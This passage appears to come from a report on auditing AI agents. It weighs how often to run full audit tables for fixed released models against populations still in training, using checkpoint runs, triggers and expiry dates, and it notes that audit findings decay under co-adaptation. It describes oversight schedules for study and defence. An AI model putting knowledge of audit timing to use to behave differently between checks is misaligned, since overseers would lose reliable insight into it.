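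The choice should depend on which agents are still learning. For a released model with fixed weights and familiar partners, a full table at release and another after any material change would probably be enough, with behavioural monitoring in between. For a population in training, auditors should run the stored situations at every saved checkpoint and produce a full table whenever a trigger fires or an expiry date passes. The safe interval between full tables depends on how fast findings decay under co-adaptation, which nobody appears to have measured yet.
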